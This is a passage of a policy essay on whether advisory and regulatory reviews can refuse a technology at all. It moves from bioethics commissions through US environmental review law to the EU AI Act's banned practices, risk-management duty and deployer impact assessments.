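*Playing God?* (2002), by the sociologist John H. Evans, argues that the whole American debate on human genetic engineering followed this pattern. Evans distinguishes two kinds of argument, using definitions quoted in Juho Ritola's 2003 review of the book. A "substantively rational" argument examines whether an act is consistent with ultimate ends or values, so people debate ends and means together, as when they ask whether parents should choose their children's traits. A "formally rational" argument takes the ends as given and looks for the most effective means, such as the technique that would select those traits with the fewest errors.

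Evans traced the debate from the 1950s to 1995, partly through citation patterns. Scientists dominated it at first, and some had ambitious plans for improving humanity. In the mid-1960s theologians challenged those goals, and legislators began to consider restrictions. Scientists responded by limiting their stated aim to relieving suffering and by steering the debate towards government advisory commissions. The commissions judged techniques against a few agreed ends, such as autonomy and beneficence, and a new profession of bioethicists formed to staff them.

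*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, describes a 1973 article in *Medical World News* that promised "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials". The article, published nearly two years before Asilomar, closely matches the retreat to medicine that Evans describes.

Evans's account of the cause is less secure. In his *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (2003), the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe objected that Evans counted people as bioethicists only if they argued about means. This excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost everyone in the field regards as its founders, and nearly makes the thesis true by definition. Ritola pointed out that some of the theologians' arguments may have faded because they were unclear. "Playing God" could mean any interference with nature, which people do every day, or doing something supernatural,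 which nobody can do.

*CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) argues that when scientists set the agenda, they narrow it to the risks they know best and then treat public dissent as a failure to understand the science. Participants at Asilomar did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably, and the organisers left out patents and the effects on farmers. The paper presents the long fight over genetically modified crops as the public reopening everything the scientists had excluded.

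The crops controversy is weaker evidence than it looks. Medicines made with recombinant DNA followed the same narrow meeting and met much less resistance, as Jasanoff and colleagues partly concede, so the agenda cannot fully explain the dispute over crops. It is also unclear whether a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented that dispute or just started it sooner. But Jasanoff and colleagues' complaint about legitimacy does not depend on the outcome. Senator Edward Kennedy said of the Asilomar scientists that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

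### The Warnock committee

The British committee on human fertilisation and embryology shows that an advisory body can discuss ends. The government set it up in July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it. Its terms of reference, which Hansard (1984) reproduces, were to consider developments in the field, their social, ethical and legal implications, and "what policies and safeguards should be applied". This wording did not assume that society would accept the new techniques. A minister told the House of Lords that the members came from a range of lay, professional and religious backgrounds.

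In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) describes how her committee approached surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else. The committee first considered whether the practice was wrong and then, separately, whether the law should stop it. Most members believed it was wrong. But they thought a law against surrogacy itself would be unenforceable and intolerably intrusive, so they recommended making it a crime only to run an agency that arranged it. For artificial insemination by donor, where the public was more divided, they recommended licensing. A review body can therefore decide that a practice is wrong without recommending a ban, so advisers who are reluctant to ban things need not avoid asking whether they are wrong.

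Warnock called the committee's view of surrogacy a moral judgment based on sentiment, and the committee had not derived it from a calculation of harms and benefits. She summed it up as not wanting to live in a society where people could trade in pregnancies. She believed that the vast majority of the public agreed, citing among other things a questionnaire in a women's magazine, which is weak support for a criminal law. Some of the doctors on the committee were at first very dubious about expressing moral opinions at all and would have preferred to stick to professional ethics.

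The committee was not allowed to consider abortion, although half its work concerned research on human embryos. It mentioned the apparent conflict between its recommendations and abortion law only once, in a footnote. The members also ruled out anything that Parliament would never pass. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the committee's report with bringing about the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, a statutory regulator that Britain created in 1990.

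### The President's Council on Bioethics

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells and announced a new advisory council chaired by Leon Kass. Gilbert Meilaender, who served on the council, quotes its founding order in *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis. The order directed the council to undertake "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of developments in biomedicine and expressly freed it from having to reach a consensus.

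In 2002 the Council unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven would have allowed such cloning under regulation. The Council published the arguments on both sides. Meilaender, who accepts Evans's history, believes the Council broke with the earlier pattern by discussing the goals of biotechnology as well as the means.

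Critics complained that Bush had stacked the Council. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called it "a council of clones", meaning clones of Kass. Meilaender replies that its members disagreed more deeply than those of any earlier national commission, and the votes on research cloning support him. But he also mentions, with approval, that the journalist Ronald Bailey studied the members' published views and predicted a 10 to 8 majority against research cloning. Bailey was very nearly right. If an outsider can forecast a commission's answer from the list of members, whoever chose them had a large part in the decision, even if he chose them in good faith.

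### Charge, members and sponsor

Membership alone does not explain why some commissions consider whether a technology should be used at all. An earlier US National Academies committee on genome editing, made up of 22 experts in biomedicine, law and bioethics, reported in 2017. Whether anyone should edit the human germline at all was "easily the most hotly debated aspect" of its work, according to *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible Under Certain Conditions*. The committee concluded that heritable editing was impermissible for now but might eventually be justified for some medical purposes. The 2020 commission had a similar mix of expertise but made no such judgment. The obvious difference is the clause in its terms of reference beginning "should society conclude", although its sponsors may also have thought that the question had already been addressed.

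The sponsor matters because of what it can do with a commission's advice. The British government was considering legislation and Bush had a funding policy to defend, so both could use advice about whether to permit a practice. The academies could not legislate, and eighteen people they had chosen would have had little standing to tell every country what to allow. That is a respectable reason for a conditional charge.

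The same conditional clause would work less well if the sponsor were the one making the decision. Suppose a city asked a panel how to score welfare applicants responsibly, if it decided to score them. The city would be leaving itself to judge whether scoring is justified, and it could easily treat a thorough answer on method as permission to begin.

### Whether appointed experts should judge ends

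Wolpe offered another explanation for the thin debate that Evans disliked. He suggested that public commissions in a liberal democracy perhaps should not debate ultimate ends, which people should argue about in newspapers, from pulpits and around watercoolers. A commission that endorsed one view of the good life would give it official backing against the views of citizens who had never chosen the commission's members.

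Evans had described a related pressure in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism* (2000). He wrote that, in the Western view of public decisions, people far removed from a problem should be able to understand and verify how others resolved it. A panel can meet that standard fairly easily when it compares error rates, but not when it objects to trade in pregnancies, because it can explain its feelings but nobody can check them. Warnock, who led a panel that made this objection, agreed that there was "no such thing as a moral expert".

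She instead concluded from it that a committee should set out the moral arguments on each side clearly so that ministers could make their case to Parliament. This seems the better answer for a body that only advises, since it can give its view on ends without settling them. Wolpe's objection is much stronger against a body whose refusal is binding, and anyone who wants to give reviewers that power over AI will have to answer it. But staying silent does not make a commission neutral either, as the 2020 condition about genetically related children shows.

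Germany's national Ethics Council handled the problem well in its 2011 report on genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Jasanoff and colleagues write that 13 members would have allowed the procedure under strict conditions and 11 would have banned it outright. The minority wrote that an "enlightened and emancipated relationship to technology" includes deciding not to use it where it violates fundamental rights. The German parliament had both opinions to consider and sided with the majority.

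## Environmental review and the duty to study alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an American law that took effect on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they build, fund or permit it. They must also compare the project with alternatives, including taking no action, so in every full NEPA review the agency has to consider, at least on paper, whether the project should go ahead at all. But an agency can sideline that question by defining the project's purpose so narrowly that only the project would meet it, and it may still choose the project even if it compares badly with the alternatives.

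### A ski resort on Sandy Butte

In 1978 Methow Recreation applied to develop a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The opinion, available on FindLaw, describes the whole environmental review.

The U.S. Code requires a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The resort was private, but it needed a Forest Service permit, and issuing that permit was a federal action. A company that builds on its own land without federal money or permission does not need a review under this law. Some federal actions also do not require a full environmental impact statement (EIS). The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*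 explains that agencies generally write a shorter assessment when they expect no significant impact or don't know how significant it will be. They need neither document if they have no discretion over the action or if it falls into a category they have excluded.

Next, the agency states the project's purpose and need. The Forest Service wanted to evaluate the site's potential for skiing and to help officials decide whether to permit it. An earlier study had ranked Sandy Butte as the best place in the state for a major downhill resort. A review with this purpose can compare large resorts with small ones, but it is unlikely to find that the valley needs something other than skiing.

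The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from no action to a resort with 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers at a time.

It then predicted the effects of each level on water, soil, wildlife, air, traffic and much else. It predicted that 31 of 75 native species would decline and 24 would increase within a decade of development. The state's game department feared that the valley's mule deer herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated 15%. Even the no-action option would cause harm, because people were going to build on private land nearby in any case, and without countermeasures their cars and wood stoves would push air quality below state standards. An agency would have missed this if it had assumed that nothing would change without the resort.

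According to the House Natural Resources Committee (2025), agencies usually publish a draft statement for at least 45 days of public comment, then a final statement, and after another 30 days a record of decision. In its study, the Forest Service recommended the second-largest resort option, with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers, and in July 1984 the regional forester decided to issue a permit.

By then Congress had considered whether the mountain should have a resort at all. It had thought about including Sandy Butte in a new wilderness area, which would have ruled out ski lifts, but in 1984 it left the mountain out. This is about as strong a case as the division-of-labour defence has, because an elected body took up the question for a specific site before the agency decided. Very few projects get that much attention from a legislature.

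### Uninformed and unwise decisions

Opponents of the resort sued, and a court of appeals held that the Forest Service had to develop measures to reduce the harm before granting the permit, and that it had to analyse the worst case if it could not get enough information about the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both rulings. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA prescribes a process, not a result, and "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if it had expected the valley to lose all its deer, provided it had properly studied and disclosed the loss.

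Under *Robertson*, an agency that has the power to refuse a project may do so after a NEPA review, but the review's findings cannot oblige it to. Stevens still thought the procedures were "almost certain to affect" what agencies decided. Publishing the harms puts pressure on officials and gives critics information they can use. It also warns other governments. In that case, most of the threat to the deer came from building on private land, which the county and the state could control but the Forest Service could not.

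Stevens added that other statutes may impose duties that NEPA does not, which is a good answer when such a statute exists. The Endangered Species Act would have protected an endangered species on Sandy Butte, but the mule deer were not endangered, and federal law required little beyond disclosure for them.

### Who decides what a project is for

Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline based at an airport in Fort Wayne, Indiana, looked at seventeen sites in four states and chose to move to Toledo, Ohio. Toledo's port authority planned to expand the city's airport for the airline and expected a thousand new jobs. The plan needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), the FAA briefly described other possibilities but studied only two options in depth: approving the plan and taking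 no action. People who lived near the Toledo airport sued.

Citizens Against Burlington argued that the FAA should have studied the option of the airline staying in Fort Wayne. The court disagreed, in an opinion by Clarence Thomas, then a circuit judge. *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington* (Kirsch and Rippy, 1991) explains the court's reasoning that an alternative is reasonable only if it achieves the goals of the federal action, and that an agency may consider what the applicant wants when setting those goals. The FAA's goal was to help launch a cargo hub in Toledo and so help the city's economy. Staying in Fort Wayne would not do that, so the FAA could leave it out.

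Thomas also wrote that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one alternative could achieve them, yet it is hard to see what alternative to a cargo hub in Toledo could have achieved the FAA's objective here. Judge James Buckley, who dissented in part, complained that the FAA had accepted the airline's "Toledo-or-bust" position when it should have been sceptical of a company that stood to benefit. Kirsch and Rippy noticed that Thomas treated economic growth as the project's purpose, although the FAA's statement had mentioned it only as a benefit.

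A review that compares only a project and no action may not show whether the project is warranted. Taking no action could not achieve the goal of launching a cargo hub in Toledo, so that option had failed before anyone considered the noise or the rare oak savanna next to the airport. It stayed in the document mainly as a baseline for measuring the project's effects. Readers could learn what no action meant for Toledo, but the FAA did not study what its refusal would mean for people living near the airport in Fort Wayne.

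Thomas had respectable reasons. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but had not told it to decide where the nation's airports should go. The FAA could approve or refuse Toledo's plan but had no power to move the airline elsewhere, so a long study of Fort Wayne might have been wasted. Thomas also asked who would decide how general an applicant's "general" goal should be if agencies had to consider it. But his answer gives most of that decision to the applicant. Kirsch and Rippy warned that any applicant could now limit a review to two options, the project or nothing, just by announcing that it would not consider changes.

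They proposed separating need from purpose. The need is the problem, which the agency should describe objectively, and the purpose is the agency's reason for preferring one solution. Suppose a region is short of electricity and a company applies to build a nuclear reactor. If the need is electricity, the agency must compare all the reasonable ways of supplying it. If the agency writes that it needs electricity, a stronger nuclear industry and economic growth, only a reactor will meet that need. A city considering an AI system could similarly rule out hiring more caseworkers by defining the need as "scoring welfare applications fairly" instead of "deciding welfare applications accurately."

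Some courts have been stricter than the D.C. Circuit. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Seventh Circuit wrote that no decision in a review matters more than which alternatives count as reasonable. It ruled against the Corps for assuming that a city and a neighbouring water district had to draw their water from a single source. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *City of Carmel-by-the-Sea v. Department of Transportation* (1996) describes a highway project whose purpose officials had revised until only one of the alternatives they had studied could satisfy it. The Ninth Circuit held that they should have looked for new ones.

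Agencies know about these cases. *Defining the Purpose and Need and Determining the Range of Alternatives* (2016), a handbook from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, notes that courts have cautioned against purposes that are too narrow. A careful drafter can avoid that criticism by choosing a purpose that three similar roads would meet but a railway would not.

### Seven County and the present law

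In 2020 a group of Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new rail lines, to let them build a nearly 90-mile railway. It would carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin towards refineries in other states. The board's environmental statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not study in detail the extra drilling in Utah or extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The board approved the line in December 2021.

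The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes what followed. The D.C. Circuit held that the board should have studied the drilling and refining, because it could refuse a line on environmental grounds and this line's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production. In May 2025, all eight participating justices of the Supreme Court disagreed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope of a review. An agency may leave out the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if it can foresee them.

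The other three justices had a narrower reason. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the board could not lawfully reject a railway because of what other people would do with its freight, so it did not have to study the harm from drilling and refining. Under this reasoning, a body has to study only the harms that could lawfully lead it to refuse a project. This limit makes some sense, since a study nobody can act on may waste money, but it also helps keep a narrow mandate narrow, because the reviewers never collect the evidence that might persuade a legislature to widen it.

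The result also resembles the imbalance in the rules for ethics boards, which count society mostly as a beneficiary. Howe reports in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review* that the Surface Transportation Board approved the rail line because its "substantial transportation and economic benefits" outweighed the environmental effects. Those benefits depended heavily on oil, but the comparison left out most of the harm from producing and refining it.

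Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta*, fears that the Court's reasoning could lead to a wider unravelling of American environmental law. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* expresses hope that the decision has ended lower courts' use of NEPA against big projects, and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenger. That record suggests that the decision will change lower courts' practice more than the Supreme Court's own.

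Congress rewrote the duty to study alternatives in June 2023. The 1970 clause required agencies to describe "alternatives to the proposed action", without further detail. The U.S. Code now requires a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". Courts and regulators had already used the purpose statement to limit the alternatives, and the statute now requires that limit.

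The new clause also mentions the no-action option, although, read literally, it requires alternatives to meet the project's purpose, which no action almost never does. The only effects of no action that the clause specifically requires agencies to analyse are "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" the project. It does not mention the benefits of leaving the project unbuilt, but readers can work these out from the project's own harms, which agencies must still report elsewhere in the statement.

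The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew all its government-wide regulations in 2025 after concluding that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies. It confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The regulations had called the alternatives "the heart of the environmental impact statement". Each agency's own procedures are now the main working rules (Pillsbury, 2026). Harvard Law School's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) reports that, under non-binding guidance from September 2025, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand". The reference to taking no action survived the withdrawal because it is in the statute.

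On 1 December 2026 the House voted 249 to 176 to send President Trump a permitting bill that would set one-year and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reports that critics fear the shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts will reduce scrutiny of environmental harm.

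### California's duty to give reasons

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), also from 1970, covers projects that state and local agencies carry out or approve. It comes closer to what the opponents of the Sandy Butte resort wanted. An agency may not approve a project that would seriously harm the environment if a feasible alternative or mitigation measure would substantially reduce the harm. If serious harm would remain after every feasible measure, the agency can still approve the project, but only after adopting a statement of overriding considerations. The statement must explain in writing which specific benefits outweigh the harm, and substantial evidence must support it.

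The order of these steps matters. The trustees of California State University planned to expand a campus on a former army base near Monterey Bay, but declined to pay for measures to deal with effects outside the campus, such as extra traffic. They declared that the expansion's benefits outweighed the harm. In *City of Marina v. Board of Trustees* (2006), California's Supreme Court rejected this, holding that an agency may weigh a project's benefits against its harm only after adopting feasible mitigation. Under *Robertson*, NEPA would have allowed a federal agency that had properly studied the traffic to leave the problem alone.

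Even when the agency approves the project, the duty to give reasons requires officials to put their names to the judgment that, for example, a thousand jobs are worth a certain amount of polluted air. Voters can then hold that judgment against them, and a court can reject the statement if it lacks evidence for the jobs. Federal agencies also explain their decisions, but NEPA does not require them to find that the benefits outweigh the harm.

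The California rule still lets a council that values jobs highly enough approve almost any harm it cannot feasibly reduce, because judges check whether the agency had evidence for its reasons, not whether they would have struck the same balance. Agencies compare alternatives that would achieve most of a project's basic objectives. This allows more alternatives than the federal wording does, but the range still depends on how the objectives are written. Canada goes further than California in one respect, by requiring a decision on whether a project's remaining adverse effects are in the public interest.

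CEQA also counts a wider range of benefits than harms. A statement of overriding considerations can cite economic, legal, social or technological benefits, but the harms they must outweigh are environmental. A city considering a data centre could count the value of the AI run there as a reason for approval. It would not have to weigh any harm the AI might do to people, unless that harm was also a change to the physical environment.

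### Stopping a project without a veto

There seems to be no reliable count of how often federal agencies choose no action. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that little information existed on NEPA reviews in general. A count of final decisions would also miss applicants who gave up earlier, those who never applied because they expected opposition, and projects that went ahead in a different form. For example, the Surface Transportation Board attached conditions to the Utah railway to reduce its environmental effects.

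Winning in court doesn't guarantee that a project gets built. The Forest Service won *Robertson*, but nobody ever built the downhill resort on Sandy Butte. The highway officials lost the Carmel case, and nobody built their road either. The Toledo cargo hub did open. Three disputes that reached appeal courts can't show how often projects go ahead in general, and local opposition, money and politics probably mattered at least as much as the reviews in the first two.

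Kavanaugh objected in *Seven County* that opponents, not all of them worried about the environment, use NEPA to block or delay construction, so that fewer projects are finished or even reach "the starting line". If he is right, a review with no power to veto projects can still stop them haphazardly, because delay favours applicants who can wait. A useful project with nervous lenders may fail while a worse one with patient owners survives, without anyone having decided whether either was warranted.

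### The turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in an old factory in south-west Memphis to train and run its chatbot Grok. The local grid could not immediately supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. In early 2025 it applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit covering 15 of them. Residents of nearby Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution, objected at a crowded public hearing, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue. The department granted the permit on 2 July 2025.

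The permit was for a source of air pollution, so the department reviewed what the turbines would emit, how much, and what equipment would control it. Objections about smog and formaldehyde were relevant. The department could require cleaner turbines or refuse a permit for turbines that broke the rules, but it had no authority to consider what Colossus would compute. Six days after the department granted the permit, Grok posted messages praising Hitler. Even if a resident had predicted this at the hearing, the department could not lawfully have refused the permit for that reason.

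NEPA would not have helped, because a county permit is not a federal action and Congress has exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA's requirement for a detailed statement. Even if the site had needed a federal permit under another law, the agency could have cited *Seven County* to justify treating a chatbot's effects as separate from the building that housed it, and many of those effects would not have been environmental.

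The health department's hearing was one of the few occasions on which the people of Memphis could formally object to Colossus, but the purpose of the electricity was not up for decision. That limit is easy to defend, because the department's staff know about nitrogen oxides and few people would want them to license chatbots. This kind of air permit review also leaves out both the benefits and the harms of a project's use, whereas the Utah railway's reviewers had to count the benefits and leave out the harms. The permitting bill that Congress sent to the President in December 2026 does single out large computing customers, in a provision that, according to EconoTimes, would make them pay the transmission costs that others incur on their behalf.

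## What legal reviews of AI uses can refuse

Several newer laws deal with what people use AI for, unlike the air permit rules in Memphis. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses and attaches conditions to others. EU data protection law requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States have rules or guidance for the AI their governments use.

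The table compares them on the same questions. A "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software, uses it. A "no" in the third column means somebody may have to state the system's purpose but does not have to justify it.

| Review | What triggers it | Must anyone defend the purpose? | Comparator | Who can say no | Is the result public? |
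|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | Selling or using AI for a listed practice | No, because lawmakers have already rejected it | None | Regulators and courts that enforce the ban | The list of bans is |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | A listed use, or a safety role in certain products | No | None | The provider, an outside assessor for some systems, and regulators afterwards | Basic registration details, for most listed uses |
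| AI Act: fundamental rights impact assessment | First use by a public body and some private ones | No | None | The deployer | A summary, for most public bodies |
| EU data protection impact assessment | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | It must be legitimate | Less intrusive ways to achieve the same purpose | The organisation, or the data protection regulator | Not necessarily |
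| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A federal system that makes or supports decisions about people | The department must explain it | Non-automated processes and not deploying | Senior officials or ministers, at the higher impact levels | Yes |
| Netherlands: fundamental rights and algorithms assessment | A public body's plan to use an algorithm | Yes, at the start | Other ways to reach the goal | The public body | Not necessarily |
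| United States: high-impact AI | Federal AI that is a main basis for decisions with significant effects | The agency must state an expected benefit | Largely up to the agency | The agency | An inventory of uses |

### Practices that lawmakers have already refused

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices for which nobody may sell or use AI in the EU. Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, give examples such as scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database and reading people's emotions at work or in school. The bans are categorical, so a regulator does not weigh the merits of one employer's plan against another's. An elected parliament and the member states' governments decided themselves whether these uses were warranted, as defenders of narrow mandates say they should.

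Somebody still has to interpret what the bans cover. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The Stanford team with the stress sensor could not simply sell it to European offices, but a buyer might argue that stress is not an emotion, or that monitoring it keeps crane drivers safe.

The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and then only in countries that have passed a law to allow it. Police normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority, which can refuse the whole operation if it is not satisfied that the particular use is necessary and proportionate. The Act gives nobody outside a welfare department a comparable power over the department's plan to score claimants.

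*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

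The new bans have limits. A company may not sell an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent. But a company that sells a general image generator breaks the rule only if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without significant technical changes, and the generator lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A designer who uses that generator to make posters breaks no rule, even if the safeguards are poor. European Union lawmakers also state that companies may continue to develop the technical ability to generate such images.

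This makes sense, because a ban on every system that could produce a nude would cover most image generators. But the same article then bans the undressing app because of its purpose, while whether it bans a general image generator depends on the generator's safeguards. So even under the list of banned practices, the review of some systems covers only how their providers built them.

### High-risk systems

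The AI Act permits high-risk systems subject to conditions. Some of these systems have a safety function in products such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. A successor to Amsterdam's Smart Check would almost certainly fall into this second group.

By listing welfare scoring as high-risk instead of banning it, lawmakers conditionally allowed the whole category. Other laws can still forbid a particular system, but the AI Act does not require anyone to reconsider whether each one should be allowed.

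A provider of a listed system can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must document its reasoning and register the system, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to provide when registering. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, so it would not cover a welfare scoring tool.

The central duty for providers is risk management, as set out in the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 9*. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them, first through design as far as is technically feasible, then through controls on the remaining risks, and finally through information and training for the deployer. The residual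 risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. A provider that cannot meet this test may not sell the system, so the test can in principle end a project.

The review is much less likely to reject a project because of its purpose. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose a fraud model is accurate and unbiased, but some people in need stop applying for benefits because they don't want a computer to score them. If no change to the model would reassure them, the provider can argue that their fear falls outside Article 9, even though it may be the best reason not to build the model. Article 9 also doesn't require the provider to show that the model is better than hiring caseworkers or leaving things as they are.

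A fair defence of that limit is that a provider controls the design of its product but not what a city does with it. It would be odd to hold a software company responsible for a council's welfare policy. But this defence works only if someone else, most naturally the deployer, has to consider the risks that design cannot reduce.

Providers also mostly do their own conformity assessments, the Act's term for checking that a system meets its requirements. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. An outside assessor can refuse a certificate to a system that fails the Act's requirements, but those requirements do not include a good reason for wanting facial recognition.

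Regulators can later order a provider to fix or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. They can also require measures to remove a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when the system complies with the Act, including Article 9. But the regulator has to find that risk, usually once the system is on sale, so the burden of proof shifts from the company to the regulator.

### What makes a risk acceptable

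The AI Act does not define acceptable risk, and its drafters disagreed about the test. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. The Commission had already insisted on the same phrase for medical devices, which ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certified the devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers had reduced risks enough, and some consultants told their clients to keep the cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

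Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, under which risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They drew on negligence law to define reasonableness. Courts in negligence cases consider how likely and severe a harm would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the value of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make cars nearly useless.

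A reasonableness standard can support refusing a system, even though it would be the lenient option for many providers. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a system might still be unacceptable after its provider had managed the risks as well as anyone could, if too much risk remained for too little benefit. A provider told only to reduce risk as far as possible could reasonably think its work was finished at that point.

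The final text follows neither draft completely. It replaces "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable risks. But it leaves out the word "reasonably" before "judged", the Parliament's proposal to weigh safeguards against a system's potential benefits, and the involvement of outside experts and stakeholders.

Scholars still disagree about whether a system's benefits count. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists the lack of risk-benefit analysis and of case-by-case risk classification among the Act's main faults. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching precautions to the severity and uncertainty of a risk, in an effort to make the existing text workable. Other lawyers think "acceptable" is broad enough to include a system's usefulness.

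The disagreement over whether to count benefits affects which systems could fail. Suppose two systems each do equally serious harm to one person in a thousand, even with every feasible safeguard in place. One helps a hospital spot patients with sepsis, and the other ranks office staff for bonuses that a manager could allocate in an afternoon. If benefits count, the hospital system might pass and the bonus system fail. Otherwise, the two should pass or fail together, and a regulator who thinks the bonus system is pointless cannot reject it for that reason.

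Counting benefits would create another problem, because the provider would be estimating the value of its own product. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that companies have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. They want affected groups, and regulators with some political legitimacy, to be involved in deciding what is acceptable. They do not trust technical standards bodies to decide this, because industry insiders dominate those bodies, which have little experience of human rights.

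They were writing about drafts, but this part of their argument applies more strongly to the law as adopted. Somebody must judge the residual risk acceptable, and Article 9 does not require the provider to ask anyone else.

Some effects would be hard to fit into any version of the test. Marchiori and colleagues describe "soft impacts", which are changes in values, norms and habits, such as the way smartphones changed how available people expect one another to be. It is often unclear whether these changes are harms at all. Marchiori and colleagues do not criticize the AI Act for leaving them out, and for most of them they recommend public debate and new institutions over regulation. That seems right for changing ideas of authorship, for example, but it is less comforting when a public office can decide the matter for everyone who needs its help. They also accept that a few disruptions will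 be so extreme that society should avoid them.

### The deployer's assessment

Article 9 leaves out many of the risks that come from how people use a system, so one might expect the deployer to consider them. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

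The deployer has to describe six things:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain

A city could complete all six items without explaining why it needs the system. It would describe how caseworkers will use the score, but not whether they could manage without one. The sixth item assumes that the system is running and that something has gone wrong. Under recital 96 of the Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers should likewise respond to the risks they find with governance arrangements, complaint handling and redress.

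The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. This is a notification, so the city does not have to wait for an answer. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, will supply a questionnaire. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can fill in parts of it by referring to its data protection assessment.

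The Article 27 assessment is still useful. A council that has to list the people it might harm may change its mind, and most public bodies must put a summary in an EU database, where opponents can find it. A deployer can also add a seventh heading about whether it needs the system, but Article 27 does not make anyone responsible for that question.

### When the duties begin

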